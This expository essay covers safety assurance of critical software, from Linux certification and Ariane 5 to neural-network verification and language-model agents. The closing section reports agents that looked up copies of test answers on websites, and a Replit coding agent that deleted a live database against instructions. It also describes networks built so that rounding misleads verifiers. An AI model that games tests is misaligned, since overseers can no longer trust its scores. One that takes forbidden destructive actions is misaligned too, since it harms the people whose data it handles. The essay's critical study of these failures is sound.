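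Each trial also has to begin from a known state, because runs are not independent if they depend on what the last run left behind. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story that the Linux kernel left part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply unpredictable starting values for its random-number generator. The generator reportedly stopped working properly after someone tidied up by setting that memory to zero.

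**Which failures people would have noticed.** The calculation requires that people detected and recorded every failure. Suppose they reported only one in ten, because most users whose machine freezes simply restart it. A clean log of 10⁸ hours then supports a much weaker limit:

> 3 / (0.1 × 10⁸ hours) = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This does not meet SIL 3. These logs support the claim at 95% confidence only if users reported at least 30% of failures, and few suppliers know what percentage their users report.

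Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the new setting must be identical to that in the old one, and one of their examples shows why. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it does not do its normal job. The supplier reasonably leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating record, and the customer may not know that the mode exists. If the customer's equipment sends that combination once in 10,000 hours, the system will fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times the SIL 3 limit, even though its inputs are otherwise exactly like those in the record.

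The setting in which software runs includes things that nobody thinks of as inputs. The developer of one moderately critical system assured assessors that the team had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the system soon stopped working as intended. Years of operation without failure where those signals were available would not have revealed the dependence to a customer who planned to install the system in a tunnel.

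Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement that exactly the recorded inputs occur again is too strict. A long sequence of inputs almost never repeats, so the requirement would rule out nearly every claim based on such a record. Past and future runs only have to come from the same source, just as a poll's sample only has to come from the population it describes. This is still very hard to show when a system moves from one product to another.

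They also point out that the conditions are less restrictive than they look. A program that shuts a plant down when the temperature rises too fast must store earlier readings, but if it returns to the same starting state after every demand, each demand is an independent trial. Some nuclear protection systems work like this. For a general-purpose operating system, a long clean record supports the more modest conclusion that serious faults are unlikely in the functions most people use every day.

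### How fast Linux changes

Linux has plenty of operating hours. It runs on 4 billion Android devices and more than 200 million servers, according to *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026). The servers alone accumulate 10⁸ operating hours every half hour.

Those hours are spread across thousands of different versions and configurations. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in Linux 6.19, released in February 2026. Version 7.3, released in October, had a record 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). A new version comes out every eight or nine weeks, so 7.3 averaged at least twelve changes an hour. By 1 November, version 7.4 had already set a new record of 19,671 changes, which *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge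 Window the Largest in Kernel History* (Slashdot, 2026) attributes to AI.

About 20,000 identical machines could collect the 3 × 10⁷ hours needed for a SIL 3 claim in the nine weeks before the next version is released. A car maker could organise that, but the claim would cover only the old version, and a car may stay on the road for fifteen years. The maker would have to either leave any faults discovered later uncorrected or install the corrections and lose the operating record that supports the claim.

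### Is Linux too large to analyse?

Codethink, a British software company, has argued for years that safety engineers need a new approach to very large software systems. In *Safety of Software-Intensive Systems from First Principles*, Albertella and Sherwood (2021) accept that rigorously analysing everything a modern system does is possible in theory but call it "not achievable in practice". They say a typical system has 10 to 100 million lines of code. Most of it has no requirements or design documents for its present use, and the code changes too quickly for traditional methods to keep up.

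The Linux source has about 41.6 million lines, of which 31.4 million are code and the rest are comments and blank lines. It has about 4,700 times as much code as the xv6 kernel. If proving Linux correct with AI agents cost as much per line as it did for xv6, the subscriptions would cost about $14 million, and the proof would have about six billion lines. This is only an illustration, because difficulty probably grows faster than size. Still, $14 million is small compared with the cost of developing a new car, so the size of Linux is a weaker argument against proving it correct than it was in 2021.

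Keeping such a proof up to date would be harder. The xv6 agents typically needed 35 minutes to repair their proofs after a change, and Linux changes about every five minutes. Many repairs could run at once. A manufacturer could also update less often, but each update would then include thousands of changes.

The lack of requirements is a more serious obstacle, and easier proofs do not remove it. Codethink describes Linux as software that anyone can adapt and extend for an ever-growing range of uses, without formal documents for its requirements, architecture or design. Proof tools could still show that the kernel never divides by zero or reads memory it should not, but someone would have to define what the kernel must do in a car before anyone could prove that it works correctly there.

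Albertella and Sherwood estimate that perhaps more than 99% of the code in a system on the scale of Linux has no safety-related purpose. Such code can still compromise safety if it runs inside the kernel, where it has unrestricted access to memory. A fault in a driver for an unrelated device, for example, can corrupt data that the brakes depend on. Manufacturers can leave out code they do not need. According to Leemhuis, in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, more than half of the code consists of drivers, and any one car needs very few of them. The amount of code to analyse is therefore far below 31 million lines, though still large.

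In Codethink's alternative, engineers first write down what they need the operating system to do for the safety-critical programs, then work out how it could contribute to an accident and derive requirements from that. They test mostly through the functions that other programs call, because the kernel's internals keep changing but its developers have a firm rule against breaking programs that use it. They also build deliberately faulty versions to find out whether the tests and the rest of the system catch the faults.

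One idea is to run the same tests on old versions, for example the last 1,000 releases. If a function passed in all of them and each release were an independent trial, the chance of the next release breaking it would be below 0.3% by the zero-failure rule. Successive releases share most of their code, so the evidence is weaker than this, and it covers only the cases in the tests.

Another approach is to make the build repeatable, so that the same source always produces the same machine code, bit for bit. If a change to the source leaves the machine code unchanged, the old test results still apply in full. This way of controlling changes works even if the software has no written requirements.

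The approach is sensible for modest claims, but testing from outside observes only a sample of the software's behaviour. Albertella and Sherwood also argue for settling for statistical confidence because the behaviour is not deterministic, but proving a safe limit does not require determinism.

Codethink has taken part in ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), a Linux Foundation project in which companies develop shared methods and tools. In October 2026, ELISA took over two established tools, according to Goodtech's *Linux dans les systèmes critiques* (2026). Cregit traces each small piece of the kernel's code to its author and the change that introduced it. Stress-ng overloads the processor, memory and other parts of a computer in several hundred ways to test whether the system stays stable. The tools improve the record of changes to the kernel and its testing, but neither can be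 used to determine what the kernel should do.

### What assessors approved in 2025

In spring 2025, two Linux-based systems passed assessments by the certification company exida. The assessment documents cover much less than the headlines, which suggested that Linux was now fit for safety-critical work.

The first was Codethink's CTRL OS. Codethink (2025) announced that the assessment "validates Codethink's safety argument" for uses up to SIL 3 and ASIL D, the strictest of the four levels in ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars. Moore (2025), in *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment*, gives exida's own account. It covers four features:

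- real-time scheduling of critical processes
- detecting when such a process uses more than its allotted time
- detecting when it misses a deadline
- stopping a process

For these, exida assessed the planned process and found that it met the relevant SIL 3 requirements. Moore lists no software version, because the assessors worked mainly from a snapshot of the documentation. They judged the test plans sufficient but did not assess specific test results. Codethink still has to complete the process and submit a final safety case before CTRL OS can count as suitable for SIL 3 applications.

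Moore also writes that modified versions do not need reassessment if Codethink follows its modification process, which exida will check in later audits. This is probably the only workable arrangement for software that changes every few weeks, but it makes the assurance of modified versions depend almost entirely on the process, which is what Ladkin's objection is about.

Ladkin congratulated Codethink on the milestone but could not work out what the company was claiming. Ladkin (2025) explains in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* that an integrity level belongs to a safety function, such as opening a relief valve before a particular reactor vessel bursts. Software takes its grade from the function it serves. CTRL OS is not tied to a specific safety function, so it has no function from which to take a grade. In a later message, Ladkin adds that exida's assessments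 normally state that a device is suitable for a safety function with specified requirements.

Ladkin's position is a little strict, because IEC 61508 lets suppliers grade a component for use according to its safety manual, and "detects a missed deadline" is precise enough for a system designer to rely on. But Ladkin is right that "Linux to SIL 3" is meaningless until someone specifies the function.

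Red Hat went further with its In-Vehicle Operating System, which in May 2025 received a certificate for ASIL B, the second-lowest level. Red Hat describes it as a "safety element out of context", ISO 26262's term for a component that suppliers develop for assumed uses instead of a particular car. Customers receive a list of those assumptions and must respect them. The first certified version runs on one Renesas chip, with others to follow. According to documentation from CentOS, a related open-source project, such a certificate covers only the operating system. Chip makers are responsible for their hardware, and car makers must certify their use of the system in their own cars.

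Jones (2025), in *It's raining Linux certifications*, reports that Red Hat's engineers extracted requirements from Linux's manual pages, which document each function for programmers, and were looking for ways to trace those requirements to tests. This is a reasonable way to rebuild missing records. The manual describes what users can expect, so it is a better source than the code itself, but it contains no requirements derived from the hazards of driving.

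Albertella and Sherwood had called the out-of-context approach "fundamentally inapplicable" to systems with complex software, because nobody can judge safety without knowing the system. Both 2025 assessments cover an operating system separately from any particular car or machine. A manufacturer can use them to start its own safety case, but neither shows that a car running Linux is safe.

### Ariane 5

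Reusing software can be unsafe even when it comes from a mature engineering process. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and self-destructed with four scientific satellites aboard. A board of inquiry led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software reused from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

The software ran in the unit that measured the Ariane 5 rocket's position and movement. One calculation converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number soon became too large to fit. The conversion failed and the unit shut down. Its backup ran the same program and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted the unit's error message as flight data and swung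 the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The Ariane 4 engineers had examined seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They deliberately left the other three unprotected to save processor time. They reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true for Ariane 4.

The calculation aligned the unit before lift-off and served no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for a while after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly if they stopped it at the last moment. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need this. The engineers kept the feature anyway because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

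An interval analysis using Ariane 5's velocities would have flagged the conversion. A realistic test would also have exposed the problem, but nobody ran the unit through the new rocket's trajectory before the flight, and the unit's specification did not include that trajectory.

A "proven in use" argument for the software would have looked strong and, unlike most such arguments, would have had good engineering records to support it. However, the board found that the source code did not explain why the three variables were left unprotected. The justification was in a large body of documents, where outside reviewers were unlikely to find it. The board's recommendations included reviewing all the flight software to find every hidden assumption about the values it would receive, and checking each one against the rocket that would carry it.

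## Neural networks trained for one task

An engineer who knew Ariane 5's velocities could have read the code and found the fault that destroyed the rocket. Reading the code of a *neural network* helps much less, because the code does little more than multiply and add, and the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs roughly match a collection of examples.

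Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that a network whose weights stay fixed after training always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are systematic. Rounding can still vary if the chip changes the order of its additions, as happens when a server batches requests, but an aircraft's designers can fix that order. People in aviation often describe the problem with AI as a lack of determinism, which is usually wrong for such a network. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a web page about a European working group on standards for AI in aircraft, mentions AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", and *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) also calls AI non-deterministic.

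### No rule for the right answer

The reactor trip has eight possible inputs and a rule that gives the correct output for each. Suppose a network must estimate an aircraft's position on the runway from an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale picture. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible pictures. No written rule identifies which of them show a runway or gives the aircraft's distance from the centreline in each. If engineers could write such a rule, they could program it directly and would not need the network.

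For a trained network, examples have to take the place of a rule that defines the right answer. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a network that finds airport signs in camera pictures. They treat the training pictures as part of the network's requirements, which at least gives reviewers something to check. But their main training set was 55% of 500 synthetic pictures, so it specified the right answer for only about 275 inputs.

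Some networks have a complete specification because they imitate a slower program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. A tester can generate as many inputs as the budget allows and compare the network's answers with the algorithm's, which makes such a network much easier to assure than one that interprets pictures.

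### One test with full coverage

Here is a network small enough to read. It takes a sensor reading x between 0 and 4:

> unit 1 = max(0, x − 1)
>
> unit 2 = max(0, 3 − x)
>
> output = unit 1 + unit 2

Each unit, or "neuron", calculates a sum and replaces it with 0 if it is negative. Engineers call such a unit a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and say it is "on" when the sum is positive. Large networks have many layers of these units, and each layer uses the outputs of the one before.

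A programmer would typically write one short loop that runs once for each unit and makes a single decision, whether the sum is negative. At x = 0 the sums are −1 and 3, so one test produces both outcomes. Because the decision contains only one condition, that test achieves full MC/DC. It would still achieve full MC/DC if training had produced 300 instead of 3, which would make the output at x = 0 a hundred times too large. Bezzecchi and colleagues confirm that a single test can give 100% structural coverage of a real network.

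In ordinary programs, unusual behaviour often has its own code, so a line that no test has run is a useful warning that some behaviour is untested. Neural networks don't give this warning because the same few lines of code produce all of a network's behaviour, so tests can run every line without triggering the unusual behaviour.

In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed measuring how many neurons a set of tests activates, instead of how much code it runs. Their *neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test. In each network they examined, a few inputs ran all the code but activated at most about a third of the neurons, so the new measure was more demanding.

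Full neuron coverage is still easy to reach without learning much about the network. In the small network, the input x = 2 achieves it by turning both units on. The output there is 2, but it rises to 3 at either end of the range, where one of the units is off.

Later studies questioned the value of coverage. Zenan Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that tests generated for coverage found errors mainly because the search method was already aimed at finding errors. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), by Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues, reported that tests generated to increase neuron coverage found fewer defects and used less natural-looking images. Dmitriev and colleagues could meet the DO-178C objectives for level D, which do not include structural coverage, but they found coverage problematic from level C upwards. They wanted more research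 on neuron measures before anyone tied them to particular levels.

### Proof by cases

Engineers who cannot specify every output can still state properties that any acceptable network must have. A typical property is that the output stays within some limit for every input in some region. For example, the region might be every version of a picture in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount, and the limit might be that the label stays the same. This property is called *local robustness*.

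Suppose the small network controls a valve and its output must never exceed 4. Interval analysis gives a range of 0 to 3 for each unit and therefore 0 to 6 for the output, a false alarm that arises because both units depend on the same reading. A solver can remove the false alarm by considering separately the cases where each unit is on or off:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Possible readings | Output | Range of output |
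|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 to 3 | (x − 1) + (3 − x) | Always 2 |
| On | Off | 3 to 4 | x − 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Off | On | 0 to 1 | 3 − x | 2 to 3 |
| Off | Off | None | | |

Within each case the output is a linear formula, so its highest value is easy to find. The output never exceeds 3, which proves the property for every reading. If the limit had been 2.5, the solver would have reported x = 4 as a counterexample.

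Two units give four cases, and 300 units give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every instance. Practical tools avoid most of the cases. If the reading is between 1.5 and 2.5, for example, both units must be on, so there is nothing to split. For units that could be either on or off, the tools first calculate rough upper and lower limits, and split only if these limits are too loose to answer the question.

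### From ACAS Xu to image classifiers

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a system for keeping drones from colliding with other aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five options: do nothing, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right.

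In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues analysed these networks with a new solver called Reluplex, which splits a unit into cases only when it has to. Each network had 300 units, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle. They proved, for instance, that many of the networks never advise doing nothing when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. They also found a counterexample to another property.

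This kind of verification is sometimes tractable beyond a few thousand neurons, although Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that it is not. The 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Leading tools now settle nearly all the problems on the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 weights each, within a couple of minutes per problem. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. In other problems, the tools check whether an estimate of a mechanical part's remaining life ever rises as signs of wear increase, or whether small changes to the numbers that represent a sentence can change its classification.

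The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it establishes. Each VGG-16 problem covers only small changes to a single photograph, affecting anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. Proofs for a thousand photographs would almost certainly not cover the next one from the camera. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, each with a clear meaning, so people can describe a dangerous encounter exactly. Faster solvers would not make this possible for images, because nobody can describe "a pedestrian at dusk" in pixels.

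The verification tools can also contain mistakes. One of the 2025 problem sets includes deliberately hidden counterexamples, which its developers used to find bugs in well-known verifiers.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

A correct proof may not apply to the network that engineers install. Many verifiers prove properties of a network that uses exact arithmetic, while real chips round after each step. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed how much the two can differ.

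On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 − 1000 gives 0 when added from left to right, but 4, the exact answer, if the machine combines 1000 and −1000 first. Someone can build such a sum into a network and use the result as a switch, so that the network behaves well under one order of addition and badly under another. Szász and colleagues built such networks, and every verifier they tested could be misled.

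Szász and colleagues designed these networks so that rounding would cause errors. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very little, and it matters most when the output is close to a limit. For a small network on a fixed processor, engineers could calculate the largest possible rounding error and require the proof to leave a margin of that size. If the error is at most 0.1, proving that the exact output never exceeds 3.9 also proves that the real output never exceeds 4. This calculation would also expose the artificial networks, because their large intermediate sums make the possible error large. For big networks, Szász and colleagues expect proofs about the deployed arithmetic to be much harder to compute.

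### The runway-alignment study

In a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine what a safety argument for a neural network would look like at level A. They apply the three overarching properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The system could help to land an aircraft whose pilots were incapacitated. The team assumed level A to make the exercise demanding.

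Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, photograph the runway. Each camera has its own perception unit, where a filter rejects pictures too unlike the training data and a network then calculates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A flight management system combines the three sets of results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The team used an existing network with layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units. Its creators had collected pictures in a flight simulator, using a simulated camera on the right wing of one type of Cessna on one runway. They reduced each picture to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, partly to keep the network simple enough for a verification tool. The table gives the mean squared error on test pictures for both outputs combined.

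| Pictures used for training | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues chose the network trained on all four conditions. It did better at night than the one trained only on night pictures, but its nighttime error was still four to six times its daytime error.

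These averages reveal little about safety, because two networks that an engineer would deal with very differently can have the same average. Suppose the errors are in metres and come entirely from the position. An average squared error of about 16 could then mean that the network is always about 4 metres out, or that it is exactly right in 99 pictures out of 100 and 40 metres out in the other (40² / 100 = 16).

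The hazard assessment starts from two catastrophic failures, loss of steering and incorrect steering. The perception units can cause either one if they all stop providing data or if their combined data is misleading. Within a unit, the network may give a wrong answer because of noise or a tilted picture. The filter may also block pictures that have changed, for example after someone replaces a sensor, and leave the system with no answer. Paul and colleagues also count a wrong answer to a normal picture as a failure condition if it could contribute to either steering failure. This is sensible, because nobody expects a network to be right every time.

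Their safety argument has three parts:

- Intent: the requirements are correct and complete, and the training data suits the conditions in which people will use the system.
- Correctness: the team trained the network properly and checked it against the requirements, using separate data.
- Innocuity: the team has identified every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and some requirement deals with each.

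Innocuity needed the most rethinking, because nobody can trace a few weights to a particular requirement. The new version lets engineers put the remedy elsewhere in the system. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of results disagree for ten cycles in a row.

The logic holds only if the list of failure conditions is complete. Paul and colleagues say that theirs is not exhaustive and that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems. A complete specification is therefore still missing, since the list that stands in for it has unknown gaps.

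The three cameras may also provide less protection than they seem to. If all three units use the same network, or networks trained on similar pictures, darkness will probably make them all worse at once, and three similar wrong answers would not trigger the announcement. When the results do disagree, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second could travel 300 metres in the ten cycles before the announcement, assuming one picture per second, the rate at which the creators collected their data. One version of the system has no human supervisor, so something other than a pilot would have to respond to the announcement.

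The argument also assumes that the cameras process pictures in exactly the same way during training, checking and flight, that other teams verify the rest of the system by existing methods, and that the people who train the network do not see the data others will use to check it. The last condition is easy to break. When the sign-finding network of Dmitriev and colleagues did worse than expected on test pictures, they studied the failures, improved the data and trained it again until it passed. This is a good way to improve a network, but it means the final score is no longer an independent check.

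Paul and colleagues do not present evidence that the premises hold for the runway network, so the study does not show that the system is safe. Its functional requirements include the aircraft's angle to the centreline but do not specify how accurate that angle must be, and they omit the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Another requirement is that the training data include every known variation that could affect the output, but the researchers exclude the quality of that requirement from the study. The researchers also leave open how to define an abnormal picture, how to test whether data is representative, and how to assign a probability to a network's failures.

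### Statistical certificates

Levy and Perl propose estimating such a probability by sampling. A public authority first decides what failure probability is acceptable and which disturbances the network must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. A tester then takes pictures that the network classifies correctly, adds random disturbances to each, and records the network's score for the most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the area under the curve above a threshold gives the probability of an error. The tester averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin to allow for chance variation.

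There is a good case for this method. Testers do not need access to the weights, it works on networks of any size, and anyone with the same sampling rules can repeat the test after an update. Levy and Perl report that on small ACAS Xu networks the estimates came within 1% of the exact probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Separating the two steps also forces someone to state openly how much risk is acceptable.

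Their example of an automatic braking system for cars is much less convincing, because it adopts aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. An error of even a hundredth of a percentage point would swamp such a figure. Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, to calculate how many samples 99% confidence requires, but they do not give the result. To keep the sampling error itself down to 10⁻⁹, it is

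> n = ln 100 / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million samples a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule needs only 4.6 billion samples, provided that none fails. A bell curve fitted to a few thousand samples has no data to support it at a probability of 10⁻⁹, which lies about six standard deviations from the middle. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve and that the formal guarantee no longer holds when they don't.

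The method also starts with pictures that the network already gets right. A network that overlooks one pedestrian in twenty in clear pictures could still get an excellent certificate if its correct answers were stable. Measuring its error rate requires ordinary pictures from real use.

Any such measurement depends on the conditions the testers sample. Pai defines a network's probability of failure as for other deterministic programs, so it changes with the frequencies of the inputs. In the runway study, the average error is about 6.4 if the four conditions are weighted equally, but it would be 15.7 for an airline that landed only at night. The data contains no snow, so there is no figure for it. Dmitriev and colleagues had only about 50 pictures of real airport signs. Even a perfect score on those would show only that the error rate is below about 6%, and only for airports and weather like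 those in the pictures.

Repeated pictures add less evidence than their number suggests. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs on the ground and has twelve pictures in which to find each one. The safety assessment allows a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missing a sign. Suppose one detection is enough and the misses are independent. A network that overlooks the sign in 49% of pictures would then meet the limit:

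> 0.49¹² ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴

But the twelve pictures show the same sign in the same light within a second or two, so a deterministic network is likely to repeat a mistake across them. If dirt or glare spoils all twelve pictures for one sign in a thousand, the system will miss five times as many signs as the limit allows, even if it finds all the others.

Statistical certification therefore makes most sense for modest targets like Pai's, where testers can collect enough varied, realistic data. It cannot yet support a claim as strong as those made for level A systems in aviation.

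### Aviation rules in late 2026

Regulators are still working out what evidence they will accept. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI, which set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. EASA presents the rules as a response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had ended in March and responses were still pending. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

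EASA also publishes concept papers to guide early applicants. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to systems that operate with no human present and to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Guidance on a technology does not mean it is approved for critical work. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's policy of initially accepting no machine-learning components at levels A or B, which would rule out the runway system.

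EASA's guidance is based on "learning assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in the data and the training, and to show that the network performs well enough on new inputs. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA sets objectives for developers, but no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use.

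EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that may fill some of this gap. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first edition to cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two strictest levels.

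The FAA has worked from individual projects instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to show that the cruising-altitude network complies with existing rules. That network is at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished network. It wants evidence about the deployed network, including its expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and how well the data covers the range of valid inputs.

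Ladkin's similar objection to integrity levels is stronger for neural networks. A reviewer who follows the records of a carefully trained network reaches only a data set and a file of weights, and still has to find out what the network does.

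## Language models and agents

Unlike the runway network, which takes 128 pixels and produces two numbers, a language model accepts any text, including requests its developers did not anticipate, and can produce any text in reply. An *agent* connects a language model to tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next action.

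A wrong answer in a chat does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can delete a file or issue a refund before anyone has read what it wrote.

### Ten steps with 50 choices

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to finish a task and can choose among 50 actions at each step. The number of possible sequences is

> 50¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁶

or about 10¹⁷. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 3,100 years, and a real agent needs seconds or minutes for a single run.

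This count includes "send an email" as one action, whatever the email contains. Even a 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word messages. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to check.

Engineers can analyze the trip program with two 32-bit readings, even though it has nearly 400 times as many possible inputs, because they can see in its code which inputs it treats alike. Nobody can do this for a language model's requests. Two requests that mean the same to a person may lead to different actions. The same request sent twice may also lead to different actions, since answers often vary even at temperature zero.

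### Permitted actions and their effects

Suppose a chemical plant lets an agent read sensor records, send messages to operators, silence an alarm for ten minutes, and reduce coolant flow within a set range. An engineer can read this list in a few seconds and check that the software gives the agent no other tools.

The list gives much less information about what the agent might cause. Silencing an alarm lets a technician replace a sensor, and reducing the flow saves energy. If the agent does both within the same ten minutes, a vessel could overheat without warning. The agent could also silence the alarm again every ten minutes, which amounts to switching it off. Engineers can forbid the harmful combinations they think of, but they cannot list them all.

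The effect of an action also depends on the state of the plant. The message "valve 3 is closed" is helpful if the valve is closed, but could kill a technician if the valve is open. In both cases the agent is only sending a message, which it is allowed to do.

A list of permissions is enough for safety if none of the permitted actions can do harm in any order or situation. The reasoning is the same as in over-approximation, because the list covers everything the agent can do. An agent that can only read records and write to a file nobody uses would meet this condition, but it would be nearly useless, because most of an agent's value comes from actions that change something.

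Permissions can also cover behaviour that nobody intended. In 2026, researchers at Princeton University checked how agents had answered a set of test questions. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports many cases in which an agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The agents needed a web browser for the task, so opening a page was permitted, but the researchers had not intended them to look up the answers. The researchers have since blocked the common sites with copies. The lookups did no harm beyond spoiling some test results, but a general permission to open web pages would also allow far more harmful actions.

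### The operating envelope

Engineers of driverless cars write down the conditions in which a car should work properly, such as the types of road and weather, and call these its *operational design domain*, or operating envelope. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can assess the safety of a general language model without one.

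A language model's hazards depend on where it is used. The sentence "double the dose" is harmless in a novel but may be deadly on a hospital ward. Until someone specifies where people will use the model, engineers cannot list its hazards, estimate their severity and probability, or compare the risk with a target. A general model has so many possible uses that Khlaaf calls assessing its risk "intractable".

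Aviation authorities avoid this problem by approving specific aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes the same for AI, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The operating envelope for each use would cover the application, the people who use it or are affected by it, how data enters and leaves, and the assets at risk. It would also cover people's characteristics, such as age and disability, because many known harms fall mostly on particular groups.

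Khlaaf's second argument is that a system isn't safe just because it does what its designer intended. AI developers often equate safety with "alignment", which means making a system's goals and behaviour fit human values. Khlaaf considers alignment a system requirement, because it describes what people want the system to do. Safety engineers ask what harm the system could do, including when it works as intended.

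Khlaaf illustrates the difference between system and safety requirements with a driverless car. The system requirement is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts off a cyclist to reach its lane meets the first requirement but breaks the second. The original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also did what its designers intended but was unsafe.

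Khlaaf argues that even a system with good intentions needs a risk assessment, because it can still cause unexpected harm. This answers the possible objection from developers that an aligned system would be safe because avoiding harm is itself a human value. Khlaaf's answer seems right, since wanting to avoid harm is not enough to discover that, for example, changing lanes can endanger a cyclist. However, the distinction between the two kinds of requirement is less sharp than Khlaaf suggests, because developers have to specify and test a safety requirement like any other.

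Keeping a language model inside its envelope is a more practical difficulty. A driverless car can compare its position with a map and stop at the edge of its permitted area, but it is harder to check whether a question falls outside a language model's envelope. Suppose a plant restricts an assistant to questions about maintenance schedules, and a technician asks when pump 2 is due for service and whether it would be all right to open it now, since it isn't running. Answering the second part requires a safety decision, but it looks like part of a question about scheduling.

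Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the probability of each hazard. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so good design practice gives less assurance about a model's behaviour than about that of ordinary software.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., February 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure how dependable agents are. It takes four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, and splits them into twelve measures. One of the incidents that prompted the work occurred in 2025, when a Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to touch it.

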